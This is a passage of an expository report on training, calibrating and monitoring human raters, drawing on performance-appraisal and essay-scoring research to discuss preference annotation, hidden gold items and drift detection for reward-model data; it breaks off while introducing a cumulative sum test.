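1. Define the dimensions. The trainer hands out the rating scales, and the group discusses what each dimension means, such as resolving conflict or motivating the subordinate.
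2. Show examples at each level. The trainer describes what to expect of a manager who deserves a 7, a 5 or a 2 on each dimension.
3. Practice. Trainees watch a manager on video and score every dimension.
4. Discuss. The group talks through the scores its members gave.
5. Compare with the experts. The trainer tells the group which score was correct on each dimension.

The group then repeats the last three steps with another manager. In Bernardin and Buckley's original version, trainees also wrote down the reasons for their scores, and the discussion came last so that they could discuss how their scores differed from the correct ones. OpenAI's training for summary comparisons was similar.

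### Why warnings about errors were not enough

Early programs mostly used error training, and psychologists judged them by whether the suspicious patterns in the scores disappeared. They often did, but accuracy didn't improve. Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) found that training reduced halo, though unevenly across the two jobs studied, and did not improve accuracy. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (1983), Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to error training, an early form of frame-of-reference training, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy and reduced leniency. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only frame-of-reference training, so error training seems to have undone some of its benefit. Bernardin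 and Pence had reported in 1980 that accuracy could fall as these errors became less common.

Training raters to avoid suspicious patterns can lower accuracy because those patterns are sometimes correct. If an employee deserves 6 out of 7 for both planning and tact, a rater who has learned to avoid high and similar scores may give a 6 and a 4. The scores show less halo and less leniency, but one of them is wrong. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (Murphy and Balzer, 1989) combined 10 studies with 1,096 raters and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of these errors and measures of accuracy.

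Warnings aren't always harmful. Another psychologist, Gary Latham, argued in 1986 that the poor results came partly from programs that taught people the wrong habits, such as avoiding certain scores. Error training improved accuracy on average in the studies Woehr and Huffcutt reviewed, which supports his argument.

Telling annotators not to favor long answers is a kind of error training and carries the same risk. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons. An annotator who chooses it 70 times has made at least 10 mistakes. If a warning lowers that number to 50, the annotator has still made at least 10 mistakes, now in favor of short answers. A developer who tracked only how often annotators chose the longer answer would think the problem was solved.

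### How much training improves accuracy

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give the best overall estimates. They express the benefit as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, report these figures from Woehr and Huffcutt and from Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*:

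| Training and outcome | Effect size (d) | Share of untrained raters whom the average trained rater beats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame-of-reference, rating accuracy (1994) | 0.83 | 80% |
| Frame-of-reference, rating accuracy (2012) | 0.50 | 69% |
| Behavioral observation, rating accuracy (1994) | 0.77 | 78% |
| Behavioral observation, accuracy about what happened (1994) | 0.49 | 69% |

(The last column assumes that accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.)

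The 2012 estimate for frame-of-reference training is probably the better one, because Roch and colleagues included more than four times as many studies. Woehr and Huffcutt found that performance dimension training reduced halo moderately but improved accuracy only a little. This suggests that raters need to learn the standard for each score as well as the dimensions.

The figures for observation training rest on less research, and practice may explain some of the gains. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested 85 students and 42 employees before training, just after it and a month later. Participants recalled the events in a short film better at each test, whichever training they had received. Those whose program combined all four kinds of training came closest to the experts when rating how well an employee did the core tasks of the job. However, students chose sessions that fit their schedules,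 so the groups may have differed from the start.

*Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tried to separate the effects of the parts of frame-of-reference training. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Explaining the standard made raters agree more with one another but did not improve accuracy beyond what the other parts achieved. A preference project that measured only agreement between annotators would have counted the explanations as an improvement.

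Training also works best when people practice the judgment they will later make. In her 1984 experiment, Pulakos had 144 students either rate how effective each manager was on five dimensions or report how many times the manager had shown each of 24 behaviors. Some students had frame-of-reference training, while others memorized the list of behaviors and learned to count them mentally. Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate effectiveness ratings, followed by the counting method and then no training. Only the counting method made the reports of behavior more accurate. Annotators who will choose between two outputs should therefore probably practice choosing, since learning to score one output at a time may help them less.

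### Four components of accuracy

A rater's average distance from the expert scores combines several different mistakes. Lee Cronbach, a psychologist, separated them in 1955. Suppose that experts and a rater score two employees on a seven-point scale:

| | Experts: planning | Experts: tact | Rater: planning | Rater: tact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Tom | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

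The rater is off by 3, 1, 0 and 0 points, so the average squared error is (9 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2.5. Cronbach's method divides this total into four components, and lower values mean better accuracy on each:

- Elevation compares the overall averages. The rater's is 4.5 and the experts' is 3.5. The gap is 1 point, which contributes 1² = 1.
- Differential elevation compares the averages for each employee, after removing the overall gap. The experts rate Mia and Tom equally, while the rater puts Mia 1 point above the rater's own average and Tom 1 point below it. This contributes another 1.
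- Stereotype accuracy compares the averages for each dimension in the same way. The experts' averages for planning and tact are equal. The rater's are 5 and 4, each half a point from the overall average of 4.5, which contributes 0.5² = 0.25.
- Differential accuracy covers what remains, which is each employee's own pattern of strengths. The experts think Mia is better at tact and Tom at planning, but the rater thinks both are better at planning. This contributes the last 0.25.

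Frame-of-reference training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. Woehr (1994), in *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, found that the training made ratings more accurate on Cronbach's measures. Roch and colleagues found the largest gains on a related measure that Borman developed, and on accuracy about employees' behavior. For each dimension, Borman's measure correlates the rater's scores for all the employees with the experts' scores. Scoring every employee a point too high doesn't lower the correlation, which depends on how the employees compare with one another. Training therefore seems to help raters tell which employees are better on each dimension.

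*Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* (2000) reports that Cronbach's components, which are summary measures, often obscure patterns in accuracy. For example, a program might improve ratings of average employees without improving ratings of excellent ones.

### Where trained and untrained raters differ

Psychologists can also study ratings without comparing them with expert scores. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, pooled four earlier studies with 471 students, of whom 302 had received 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training. The rest had heard the dimensions defined and watched a general film about assessing performance. Everyone then rated two 15-minute videos of executives meeting a subordinate. One executive had performed below average on most dimensions and the other above average. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in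 the ratings came from each source:

| Source of variation | Trained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between the weak and strong executives | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters' disagreement about the size of that difference | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Remaining disagreement and random error | 25.4% | 39.6% |
| Everything else, including university and dimension | 6.9% | 4.2% |

The difference between the two executives accounted for more than half of the variation in trained raters' scores, compared with a third for untrained raters. Much of this increase came from closer agreement among raters, since the average gap between the executives' scores grew only from about 0.9 to 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 5.

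Training mainly affected ratings of the weak executive, whose average overall score was 2.94 from untrained raters and 2.67 from trained ones. The strong executive's scores barely differed, at 3.93 and 3.86. Gorman and colleagues conclude that training is most useful for recognizing poor performance. But the study used only two videos, so something else about the executives, such as their age or attractiveness, could explain the result. The untrained group also had no practice video, so practice alone may account for part of the difference.

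Closer agreement among raters didn't always bring their scores nearer to the experts'. The expert score for the weak executive's leadership was 2.7. Untrained raters averaged 2.82, while trained raters averaged 2.44, which was further from the expert score.

### The problem with true scores

Psychologists often call the expert scores in these experiments "true scores", so "accuracy" means closeness to the experts. Sulsky and Balzer criticized this practice in 1988 because studies define true scores in different ways, experts disagree, and the scores may not match the idea of performance they are supposed to represent. They preferred the term "true score estimates". Researcher gold labels have much the same problems. Gorman and colleagues got their expert scores from three graduate students with an average of three years' experience, who rated each video separately and then met and agreed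 on final scores.

The best reply comes from experiments whose scores were made more carefully. Borman, in *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness*, describes 16 scripts about managers and recruiting interviewers. The scripts set a planned level of performance on each dimension, so the experts weren't the only source for how good a performance was meant to look. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), 14 experts rated the filmed performances. Their median intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.97. The experts could study the scripts before rating, an advantage the trainees didn't have.

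Pulakos later asked ten experts to count specific behaviors in eight of the videos. Scores based on these counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the original true scores, so the true scores probably weren't just one panel's impressions. The agreement doesn't show which behaviors make a good manager, because both methods relied on similar ideas about that.

The strongest evidence for the objection is a master's thesis, *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes* (Cotten, 2004). Cotten asked students what makes a professor effective or ineffective, then trained other students on a standard that partly contradicted those answers. The trainer told them that rushing through the material, standing motionless and acting superior were effective teaching, and cited research that didn't exist. Five graduate students received the same training and then supplied the expert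 scores for written descriptions of professors.

Trained students' ratings were closer to the expert scores than untrained students' ratings were. The average squared distance was 1.48 for trained students and 1.99 for untrained students, which means typical errors of about 1.2 and 1.4 points (the square roots) on a five-point scale. The trainees' own opinions of good teaching also moved toward the invented standard, and the change was still present a week later. All five behaviors whose value Cotten had reversed gained favor, except requiring class participation.

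Some of the gain may have come from ordinary parts of the training, such as seeing the rating form, and from behaviors that students already considered effective. But the usual measure of accuracy couldn't show that part of the standard was false, because the experts had learned the same standard. Similarly, a rise in annotators' agreement with researchers after training can't show whether the researchers' standard is correct.

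### Applying the results to preference annotators

Comparing two outputs removes some of the errors that appraisal training tries to correct. Suppose the rater in the earlier example had to choose the better employee, giving planning and tact equal weight. Elevation wouldn't matter, because generous scores help Mia and Tom equally. A general tendency to give high marks for planning wouldn't matter either. Differential elevation would, because the rater would choose Mia while the experts consider them equal. If the question were only who plans better, differential accuracy would matter too, because the rater would choose Mia while the experts would choose Tom. Borman's measure comes close to testing this last kind of choice, so the large gains on it are encouraging for preference projects.

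But most annotators have to make an overall choice, and frame-of-reference training usually covers one dimension at a time. An annotator can learn to score accuracy and coverage exactly as the researchers do and still weigh them differently. Someone using the experts' scores would choose Tom if they cared more about planning and Mia if they cared more about tact. To teach such trade-offs, a developer would need practice comparisons in which the dimensions conflict, and the researchers' reasons for their choices.

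The videos in these experiments also differed more clearly than many model outputs do. Researchers often scripted performances at different levels or chose recordings with obvious good and bad behavior. If training mainly helps people recognize poor work, as Gorman and colleagues suggest, it may help annotators reject a summary with an invented claim but help them little in choosing between two good summaries.

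Annotators who have passed a screening test may also gain less from training than the students in the studies that Gorman and colleagues pooled. At each university, 60% to 77% of those students had never rated anyone's performance, so they had a lot to learn. Experienced raters don't always benefit. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. With so few surgeons, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

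Appraisers also have to remember what an employee did, whereas annotators can reread both outputs. Memorizing behaviors therefore matters less for annotators, though learning what to check may still help.

Most of these experiments measured ratings soon after training. Cotten followed up after a week and Rosales Sánchez and colleagues after a month, while annotators may work on a project for much longer. People who grade clinical exams still receive the same four kinds of training, and many institutions require them to take refresher courses. But none of the studies in a 2026 review, *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, tested whether refreshers work, so developers can't learn from them how often to retrain annotators.

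## What essay scoring shows about severity, consistency and imposed standards

Testing organizations face much the same problem as preference projects, often on a larger scale. They hire hundreds or thousands of people to score student essays and train them to match senior readers' scores. Studies suggest that this training makes most raters more consistent but leaves some harsher than others. Harshness matters little when one person compares two texts. Differences in what people value matter more, and critics of essay scoring have argued since the 1980s that training hides these differences by imposing a shallow standard.

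### How readers disagree without training

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 distinguished readers grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to find out why people disagree. Of the nine possible grades, 94% of the papers received at least seven, and no paper received fewer than five different grades.

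With 53 readers, a few unusual opinions can fill most of a nine-grade scale, so the correlation between readers is more informative. Its median was 0.31. A correlation ignores severity, so the low figure reflects disagreement about which papers were better. If grades follow a bell curve, the chance that two readers put a random pair of papers in the same order is:

1/2 + arcsin(0.31)/π ≈ 60%

Had these readers compared papers instead of grading them, they would have agreed only a little more often than coin tossers.

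Chance and readers' personal quirks accounted for more than half of the variation in grades. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement and five "schools of thought", groups of readers with similar grading standards. Readers in the same profession didn't share a standard, and those in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

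### How testing programs train raters

Training gives raters a common standard, mostly through examples. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, describes the procedure for a practice writing test in Georgia. Tenth graders wrote persuasive essays about whether schools should offer online courses, and raters scored them from 1 to 5 on ideas, organization, style and conventions (grammar, usage and mechanics).

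1. Choose the examples. Four experts, who had helped develop the test and its rubric, separately scored about 175 essays. They used an essay only if at least three of them had given it the same score.
2. Study the benchmarks. For each quality, raters read the rubric and 18 benchmark essays, each with a note explaining its score. If three experts had given a 2 and the fourth a 3, the benchmark was labeled 2+ so that raters could see the range within a score.
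3. Practice. Raters scored ten more essays and read the explanation after each one.
4. Discuss. Raters took their questions to a trainer, either alone or in a group.

Many programs then require raters to pass a qualifying set. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers a test that about 1.7 million American students took in 2017. To score its short written answers, raters needed a four-year degree, an interview and references. After training, they had to match the expert scores on at least 70% of the answers in one of two ten-answer sets. Any score more than one point from the expert's meant failing that set. During live scoring, supervisors compared raters with experts and with one another, and gave feedback to those who needed it.

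Two short sets let many weaker raters through. Leaving aside the rule about large errors, someone whose true rate of exact agreement is 60% would pass a ten-answer set 38% of the time and at least one of two sets 62% of the time. Qualifying results still slightly predicted later accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 2, live scores differed from the expert scores by an average of 0.15 points. Raters who had made a large error while qualifying were about 0.02 points less accurate than others with the same rate of exact agreement. The study couldn't show how those who failed would have done, because they never scored live answers.

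Among the 1,329 raters who qualified, differences between individuals accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between student answers accounted for 22%. Experience, education and current work as a teacher had no detectable effect. A developer who finds low agreement on preference data may therefore learn more from examining difficult items than from looking for bad annotators, at least after screening has removed the worst ones.

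### Separating a rater's severity from a writer's ability

An essay can get a low score because the writer is weak, the topic is hard or the rater is harsh. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates these influences separately. *The Analysis of Rater Effects* explains that the "facets" of a writing test are the student, the prompt and the rater. The model predicts the odds that a rater gives a certain score, k, rather than the next lower one:

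log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of score k, θ is the writer's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task and α is the rater's severity. The threshold τ_k reflects how hard it is to move up from score k − 1 to score k. θ, δ, α and τ_k are all in logits, the units of log-odds.

Suppose that a writer with an ability of 0.5 does a task with a difficulty of 0. Scores run from 1 to 4, with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. A severe rater has α = 0.5 and a lenient one has α = −0.5. For the step from 2 to 3, the equation gives:

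Severe rater: 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 − 0 = 0, so a 3 is as likely as a 2

Lenient rater: 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1, so a 3 is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as a 2

Doing the same for the other steps gives the chance of each score:

| Score | Severe rater | Lenient rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 41% | 18% |
| 3 | 41% | 50% |
| 4 | 9% | 30% |
| Average score | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The lenient rater would give the same essay about 0.6 points more on average. To estimate severity, a program needs raters to score some of the same essays, or to be linked through other raters who do. Otherwise, the model can't distinguish a harsh rater from one who happened to get weak essays.

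The model also measures consistency by comparing a rater's actual scores with the scores it predicts. A rater who is always one point too harsh is severe but consistent. A rater who is a point too harsh on half the essays and a point too generous on the other half may have average severity, but their scores will be hard to predict.

Some programs use the severity estimates to correct students' scores. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, describes an English test that the Australian government used for immigration decisions. Two raters scored each performance, and the reported score allowed for their harshness and the difficulty of the tasks. Raczynski warns that these corrections can introduce errors, because a rater who is usually harsh may have scored a particular essay accurately. Alternatively, experts can reread essays near a pass mark if the rater's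 scoring pattern looks suspicious.

### Whether training removes differences in severity

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, applied the model to 16 raters of an English placement exam at UCLA, half of them experienced. Before and after training, they scored overlapping sets drawn from 60 essays. The inexperienced raters started out harsher and less consistent. After training, the gap between the two groups was smaller and most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making raters' scores predictable than at making raters give identical scores. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

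Eckes cites several other studies of language tests in which marked differences in severity remained after training, and one in which they persisted in groups of raters for three years. Training can still reduce these differences. In a 2007 experiment by Knoch, Read and von Randow, which Raczynski reviews, 16 raters scored 70 essays before and after training. Eight trained online at their own pace and eight trained face to face. Both groups became more consistent. Online training reduced extremes of severity and leniency more, while face-to-face training did more to stop raters from giving an essay the same score on every quality. Because the groups were small and not randomly assigned, differences between the raters could easily explain the different results for the two methods.

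Raczynski ran a larger comparison that randomly assigned 66 raters to group or self-paced training. The 62 who finished then scored the same 50 essays, and a score counted as accurate if it exactly matched the experts' score. On style, a typical rater matched the experts 73% of the time, with no significant difference between the methods. On conventions, the estimates were about 75% after group training and 71% after self-paced training, but this difference wasn't significant in the model that best fit the data. Raczynski concluded that the cheaper self-paced method was equally effective.

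The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Raters trained in only six groups, and after accounting for this grouping, the study had a 35% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, by its own calculation. The experiment also can't show how much raters learned from either method, because every rater had already worked on at least one high school scoring project and there was no comparison group that skipped the training.

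Raters still varied after training in how often they matched the experts. The estimates for style imply that about two-thirds of them would have done so between 68% and 78% of the time. Agreement also depended on the essay. A self-paced rater would match the experts' style score on about 77% of the essays where all four experts had agreed, but on only 65% of those where one expert had differed by a point. Some of the disagreement that looks like poor training may therefore reflect uncertainty in the experts' scores.

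Davis (2014) found that raters of a speaking test were already about as consistent, and as similar in severity, as raters in working programs before they had received training or seen the rubric, possibly because they had example responses during that first session. *How do raters learn to rate* (2022) found that raters' performance followed a three-stage pattern resembling a U-shaped learning curve rather than improving steadily, so a single test soon after training may be misleading.

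### Why severity cancels when one person compares two outputs

Much of this research concerns a problem that comparisons avoid. Let θ_A and θ_B now stand for the quality of two outputs, A and B, which the same annotator scores for the same prompt. The Rasch equations are:

Output A: log-odds = θ_A − δ − α − τ_k

Output B: log-odds = θ_B − δ − α − τ_k

Subtracting the second from the first leaves θ_A − θ_B. The annotator's severity disappears, along with the task's difficulty and the threshold.

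The same thing happens if an annotator passes or fails each output. Suppose A has a quality of 1 and B a quality of 0, with the difficulty and threshold both at 0. A severe annotator (α = 1) passes A 50% of the time and B 27% of the time. A lenient one (α = −1) passes A 88% of the time and B 73% of the time. If each annotator's decisions on A and B are independent, then when either annotator passes only one output, it is A 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models, gives the same probability that A is preferred to B.

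A developer who collects only comparisons therefore has little reason to train annotators to be less harsh. Severity does matter if a different person scores each output, if annotators also judge whether an output is good enough to use, or if an annotator is harsher on some kinds of output than on others.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) give an example of the last case in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. They applied the many-facet Rasch model to about 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 annotators had rated on ten aspects of hate speech, such as insult and violence. After allowing for how hateful each comment was, they found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. If such an annotator had to choose the more hateful of two comments, their general severity would cancel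 out, but their extra sensitivity to one group would not if only one comment targeted it. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling this bias because they doubt that such ratings have a single correct answer.

Land and Bikel's 2026 audit of preference benchmarks used a related model to find faulty labels, not to measure how individual annotators judge.

### What severity training leaves out

Once severity has canceled, annotators can still disagree about how much each quality matters. Suppose output A leads by 2 units on completeness and output B leads by 2 units on brevity. If an annotator gives completeness a weight of w_c and brevity a weight of w_b, the log-odds of choosing A are:

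2 × w_c − 2 × w_b

| | Weight on completeness | Weight on brevity | Log-odds of choosing A | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator | 1.0 | 0.5 | +1 | 73% |
| Second annotator | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1 | 27% |

On pairs like this, the two would agree only 39% of the time, less than the 50% expected if both chose at random. Training either of them to score more generously would not change that rate.

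Georgia's raters never had to settle such a conflict, because they gave separate scores for ideas, organization, style and conventions, so the experiment can't show whether training aligns the weights people give to different qualities. Holistic scoring, in which a rater gives an essay one overall score, is closer to what preference annotators do, and it has drawn the most serious criticism.

### Charney's objection to trained agreement

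Charney argued in an influential 1984 article that the conditions that make holistic scores reliable may also make them superficial. According to Lumley's summary, she thought that training, monitoring, peer pressure and fast reading increase agreement, while tiredness, personal criteria and thoughtful responses reduce it. On this view, raters agree because they read quickly and look for the same simple things. If a program's benchmarks teach raters to reward a clear thesis, neat paragraphs and correct spelling, they could all give a 2 to an untidy essay with an original argument, even though readers with more time might consider it the best in the pile.

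Some later findings are consistent with this worry. Research reviewed in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found lower agreement on longer answers and on questions that required more complex thinking. In another study it cites, essay length and variety of vocabulary explained 25% of the differences in how easy essays were to score. Shorter essays and those with more varied vocabulary were easier. A program that chooses its benchmarks by expert agreement, as Georgia's did, will therefore tend to pick simpler texts.

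White, a specialist in writing assessment, rejected the assumption that disagreement is error. In a passage from 1990 quoted by Brown, in *Multiple Views of L1 Writing Score Reliability*, he argued that differences of opinion about essays can combine to bring the final evaluation nearer to accuracy. The 1961 experiment shows how this could work. If an average pair of readers had a correlation of 0.31, the average grade from all 53 would correlate with the average from another 53 similar readers at about:

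(53 × 0.31) / (1 + 52 × 0.31) ≈ 0.96

Individual readers disagreed widely, but the 53 readers as a group would have ranked the essays reliably without any training. A testing program can't afford that many readers for each essay, and many preference projects pay for only one judgment per comparison.

### Replies to the objection

Lumley cites evidence from Huot in 1993 that thoughtful reading doesn't necessarily reduce reliability, and Lumley's own study supports this. Four experienced raters of the Australian immigration test described their thinking aloud while scoring 24 texts. Each spoke between 10,350 and 17,500 words, or roughly 430 to 730 per text, including anything they read aloud from the texts and the rating scale. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. People can evidently consider a text at some length and still agree, though these four had similar backgrounds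 and a record of reliable scoring.

The raters' comments also suggest that training hadn't replaced their own judgment. Each formed a complex impression on first reading, then tried to reconcile it with the wording of the scale, which didn't cover every case. *Raters' Task Definition* found that some raters relied on a quick general impression, while others scoring the same texts analyzed the criteria before choosing a score. This is evidence that training doesn't make everyone apply one rule mechanically. It also means that two people can give the same score for different reasons, which an agreement rate can't reveal.

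Testing programs can answer the objection more directly by checking whether essay scores predict other measures of ability. One study compared 14 newly trained raters, who had all passed an accuracy test, with 16 experienced raters. The two groups' scores were about equally reliable and correlated similarly with those measures. Short training therefore seems to have produced scores about as useful as experts' scores. But the study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training made the scores more valid.

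Such a test would be possible because removing random error has a predictable effect. If training only makes raters less erratic, the correlation between their scores and an outside measure should rise in proportion to the square root of their agreement. Suppose training raises the correlation between two raters from 0.31 to 0.71, and one untrained rater's scores correlate at 0.30 with students' later writing grades. The trained rater's correlation with those grades should then be about 0.30 × √(0.71 / 0.31), or 0.45. If it stays at 0.30, training has made raters agree on something that doesn't help predict the grades, as Charney feared. If it rises above 0.45, the new standard probably predicts grades better than the one untrained readers shared.

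College placement tests are well suited to checking scores against an outside measure, because teachers soon notice when a student is in the wrong course. *Moving Beyond Holistic Scoring Through Validity Inquiry* (O'Neill, 2024) presents William L. Smith's studies of the University of Pittsburgh's placement test in the 1980s and 1990s as a model for people who run writing assessments. Grades and teachers' opinions are also flawed, and a teacher who shares the raters' taste may repeat their mistakes. The check is most convincing when the outside measure comes from people who never saw the benchmark essays.

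## Hidden gold items and the detection of drift

Screening and training take place before most of the live work, and annotators may later tire, start to rush or slowly change what they reward. To catch this, developers mix comparisons with known answers into the live work without marking them. These hidden gold items are useful only if annotators can't tell them from the other comparisons and the items still resemble the outputs annotators are judging. In OpenAI's 2019 project, both conditions failed as the model changed.

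### Scale AI's benchmark items

Ziegler and colleagues left quality control to Scale AI, which adapted its usual system to a subjective task and a very fast turnaround. The system had five steps:

1. Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators, using the researchers' instructions.
2. The trusted annotators judged a large number of items, all written by the original language model. If several of them chose the same output, Scale used the item as a benchmark.
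3. Scale mixed these benchmarks into the work of a larger group of freelancers.
4. A statistical model estimated how far Scale could trust each freelancer on each category of item. The less certain Scale was, the more it could gain by sending that person benchmarks instead of real items.
5. Scale removed freelancers who did badly on the benchmarks.

Ziegler and colleagues don't describe the statistical model, but it makes sense to vary the number of benchmarks because one more benchmark provides much more information about a newcomer than about someone who has already answered many. If a newcomer gets 8 of 10 right, the estimate of their accuracy has a standard error of about 13 points. For someone who has got 80 of 100 right, it is 4 points.

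The project did not use benchmark answers as training data, and it discarded labels from workers who performed poorly. In a short training run, this checking could easily cost more than the labels. In longer runs, the extra cost was modest, and a developer can spread it over several projects by keeping the workers who do well.

Most of the benchmarks reflected the judgment of Scale's trusted annotators, and Scale only sometimes compared answers with a small number of gold labels from the researchers. If the trusted annotators shared a habit of judgment, they would have agreed on items where that habit decided the answer, and Scale would have penalized freelancers who answered those items differently. This might help explain why annotators agreed with one another about Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, but nobody tested this explanation.

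### Why poor work got through

At the start of training, benchmarks and live items looked alike because the same model had written both. The model then learned to copy whole sentences, while the benchmarks still contained the original model's looser summaries. A freelancer who noticed the difference could have labeled the benchmarks carefully and rushed the rest. Ziegler and colleagues report that the benchmarks became distinguishable, but they don't report that anyone took advantage of this.

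The benchmarks would also have become less informative about honest freelancers, because someone who can spot an invented detail in a loose summary may still be poor at choosing between four sets of copied sentences.

Slow detection was a separate problem, because the researchers collected labels while the language model was training and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. In the largest runs, at most about 3,200 new labels therefore arrived between retrainings. Suppose 20 freelancers shared the work equally and Scale needed 340 of one person's labels to notice a decline. By then the group would have supplied 6,800 labels, and the researchers would have trained the reward model on some of the bad ones at least twice. Each retraining started from scratch, so they could have left the bad labels out of the next one, but the language model would already have trained against the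 faulty reward model.

The researchers often noticed a drop in data quality only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after. They recommended collecting labels in batches, as the 2020 summarization project later did, and keeping the reward model fixed while the language model trains.

### Shared pools and researcher relabeling

In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to only one annotator, but they drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's items from a shared pool, which let them compare annotators' answers to the same items. Researchers don't have to label anything in a shared pool, but the team regarded the resulting agreement rates as a crude measure of quality. For example, agreement stays high if everyone's judgment changes in the same way.

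The researchers also occasionally judged comparisons themselves and measured their agreement with each annotator. Relabeling finished work has a big advantage over planting gold items, because annotators have already answered and can't recognize which items are being checked. If researchers draw the items at random from recent work, the check also reflects changes in the model's outputs. They should judge without seeing the annotator's choice, which might sway them.

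The disadvantage is the amount of researcher work. Checking 50 items for each of 20 annotators takes 1,000 researcher judgments, and each annotator's agreement rate still has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

Stiennon and colleagues also used these measurements to set a confidence threshold for each annotator. Annotators had marked how confident they were in each choice, and the researchers expected labels above the threshold to agree with their own 80% of the time. They used only these labels to choose between reward models, but for training, low-confidence labels were better than none. A poor agreement score is therefore a good reason to review an annotator's work, but not necessarily to discard it.

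### What essay scoring shows about drift

Testing programs similarly mix essays that experts have already scored into raters' live work, and check whether the raters' scores drift from the experts' over days or years.

*Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews several studies that found changes in raters' severity over time. Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied trained raters on a large test for seven rating days and found differences in severity on each day. Lunz and Stahl (1990) followed the grading of essays and oral exams over three periods and found severity significantly unstable in two of them. In a 1991 study of dramatic performances, raters' severity changed significantly within a month, whatever their expertise.

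A rater's severity cancels out when they compare two outputs, so changes in accuracy matter more to preference projects than changes in severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, applied a version of the Rasch model to the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take for college credit. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly during scoring, while others began to use the scoring scale differently. Park's simulations suggest that changes in accuracy are also more damaging. Changes in raters' ability to tell better essays from worse ones affected how accurately a statistical model sorted the essays into score levels more than changes in severity, which had little effect.

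Changes in accuracy may also be hard to detect. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested their detection methods on simulated raters in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*. The methods worked fairly well for several kinds of drift, especially when the changes were moderate or large. They had a better than even chance of detecting practice and fatigue effects only when those effects were very large.

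Over longer periods, a rater's past record can become a poor guide to their current performance. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Their individual severity and consistency weren't stable, so predicting one year's performance from the last was difficult, though not impossible. An annotator who passed a screening test a year ago may likewise need to be tested again.

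Drift can still have little effect on final scores. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes drift in English scores across yearly administrations of a test. Raters became slightly harsher on short answers, while results for essays were mixed. The total effect on students' results was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in showing that its scoring is stable, but the result is plausible because some raters become harsher and others more lenient, and these changes partly cancel out. A preference project with 20 annotators can rely less on such cancellation.

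A developer can test a method for detecting drift by creating drift on purpose. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* describes an experiment in which ten raters scored 134 essays over four days, a quarter each day. The researchers gave five more raters special instructions, such as to become a little harsher or more lenient every day. They also shuffled the essays separately for each of the ten ordinary raters, so that a run of weak essays on one day was less likely to look like a harsh day. In a preference project, a few staff members could start choosing the longer output on a date that only they know, and the developer could see how long the checks take to detect the change.

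### An alarm for falling accuracy

An annotator's overall score on hidden gold items falls slowly when their accuracy declines. Someone who gets 80% of the first 400 items right and 65% of the next 50 still averages 78%. A score based on only the last 20 items falls faster, but it has a standard error of about 9 points, so it often drops by chance.

The cumulative sum test, long used in factories to notice when a process goes wrong, adds up recent evidence of a decline and ignores earlier good work. The developer first chooses an acceptable accuracy and a level of accuracy that would be a problem, for example 80% and 65%. Each answer then changes the sum by the logarithm of how much more likely that answer is at 65% than at 80%:

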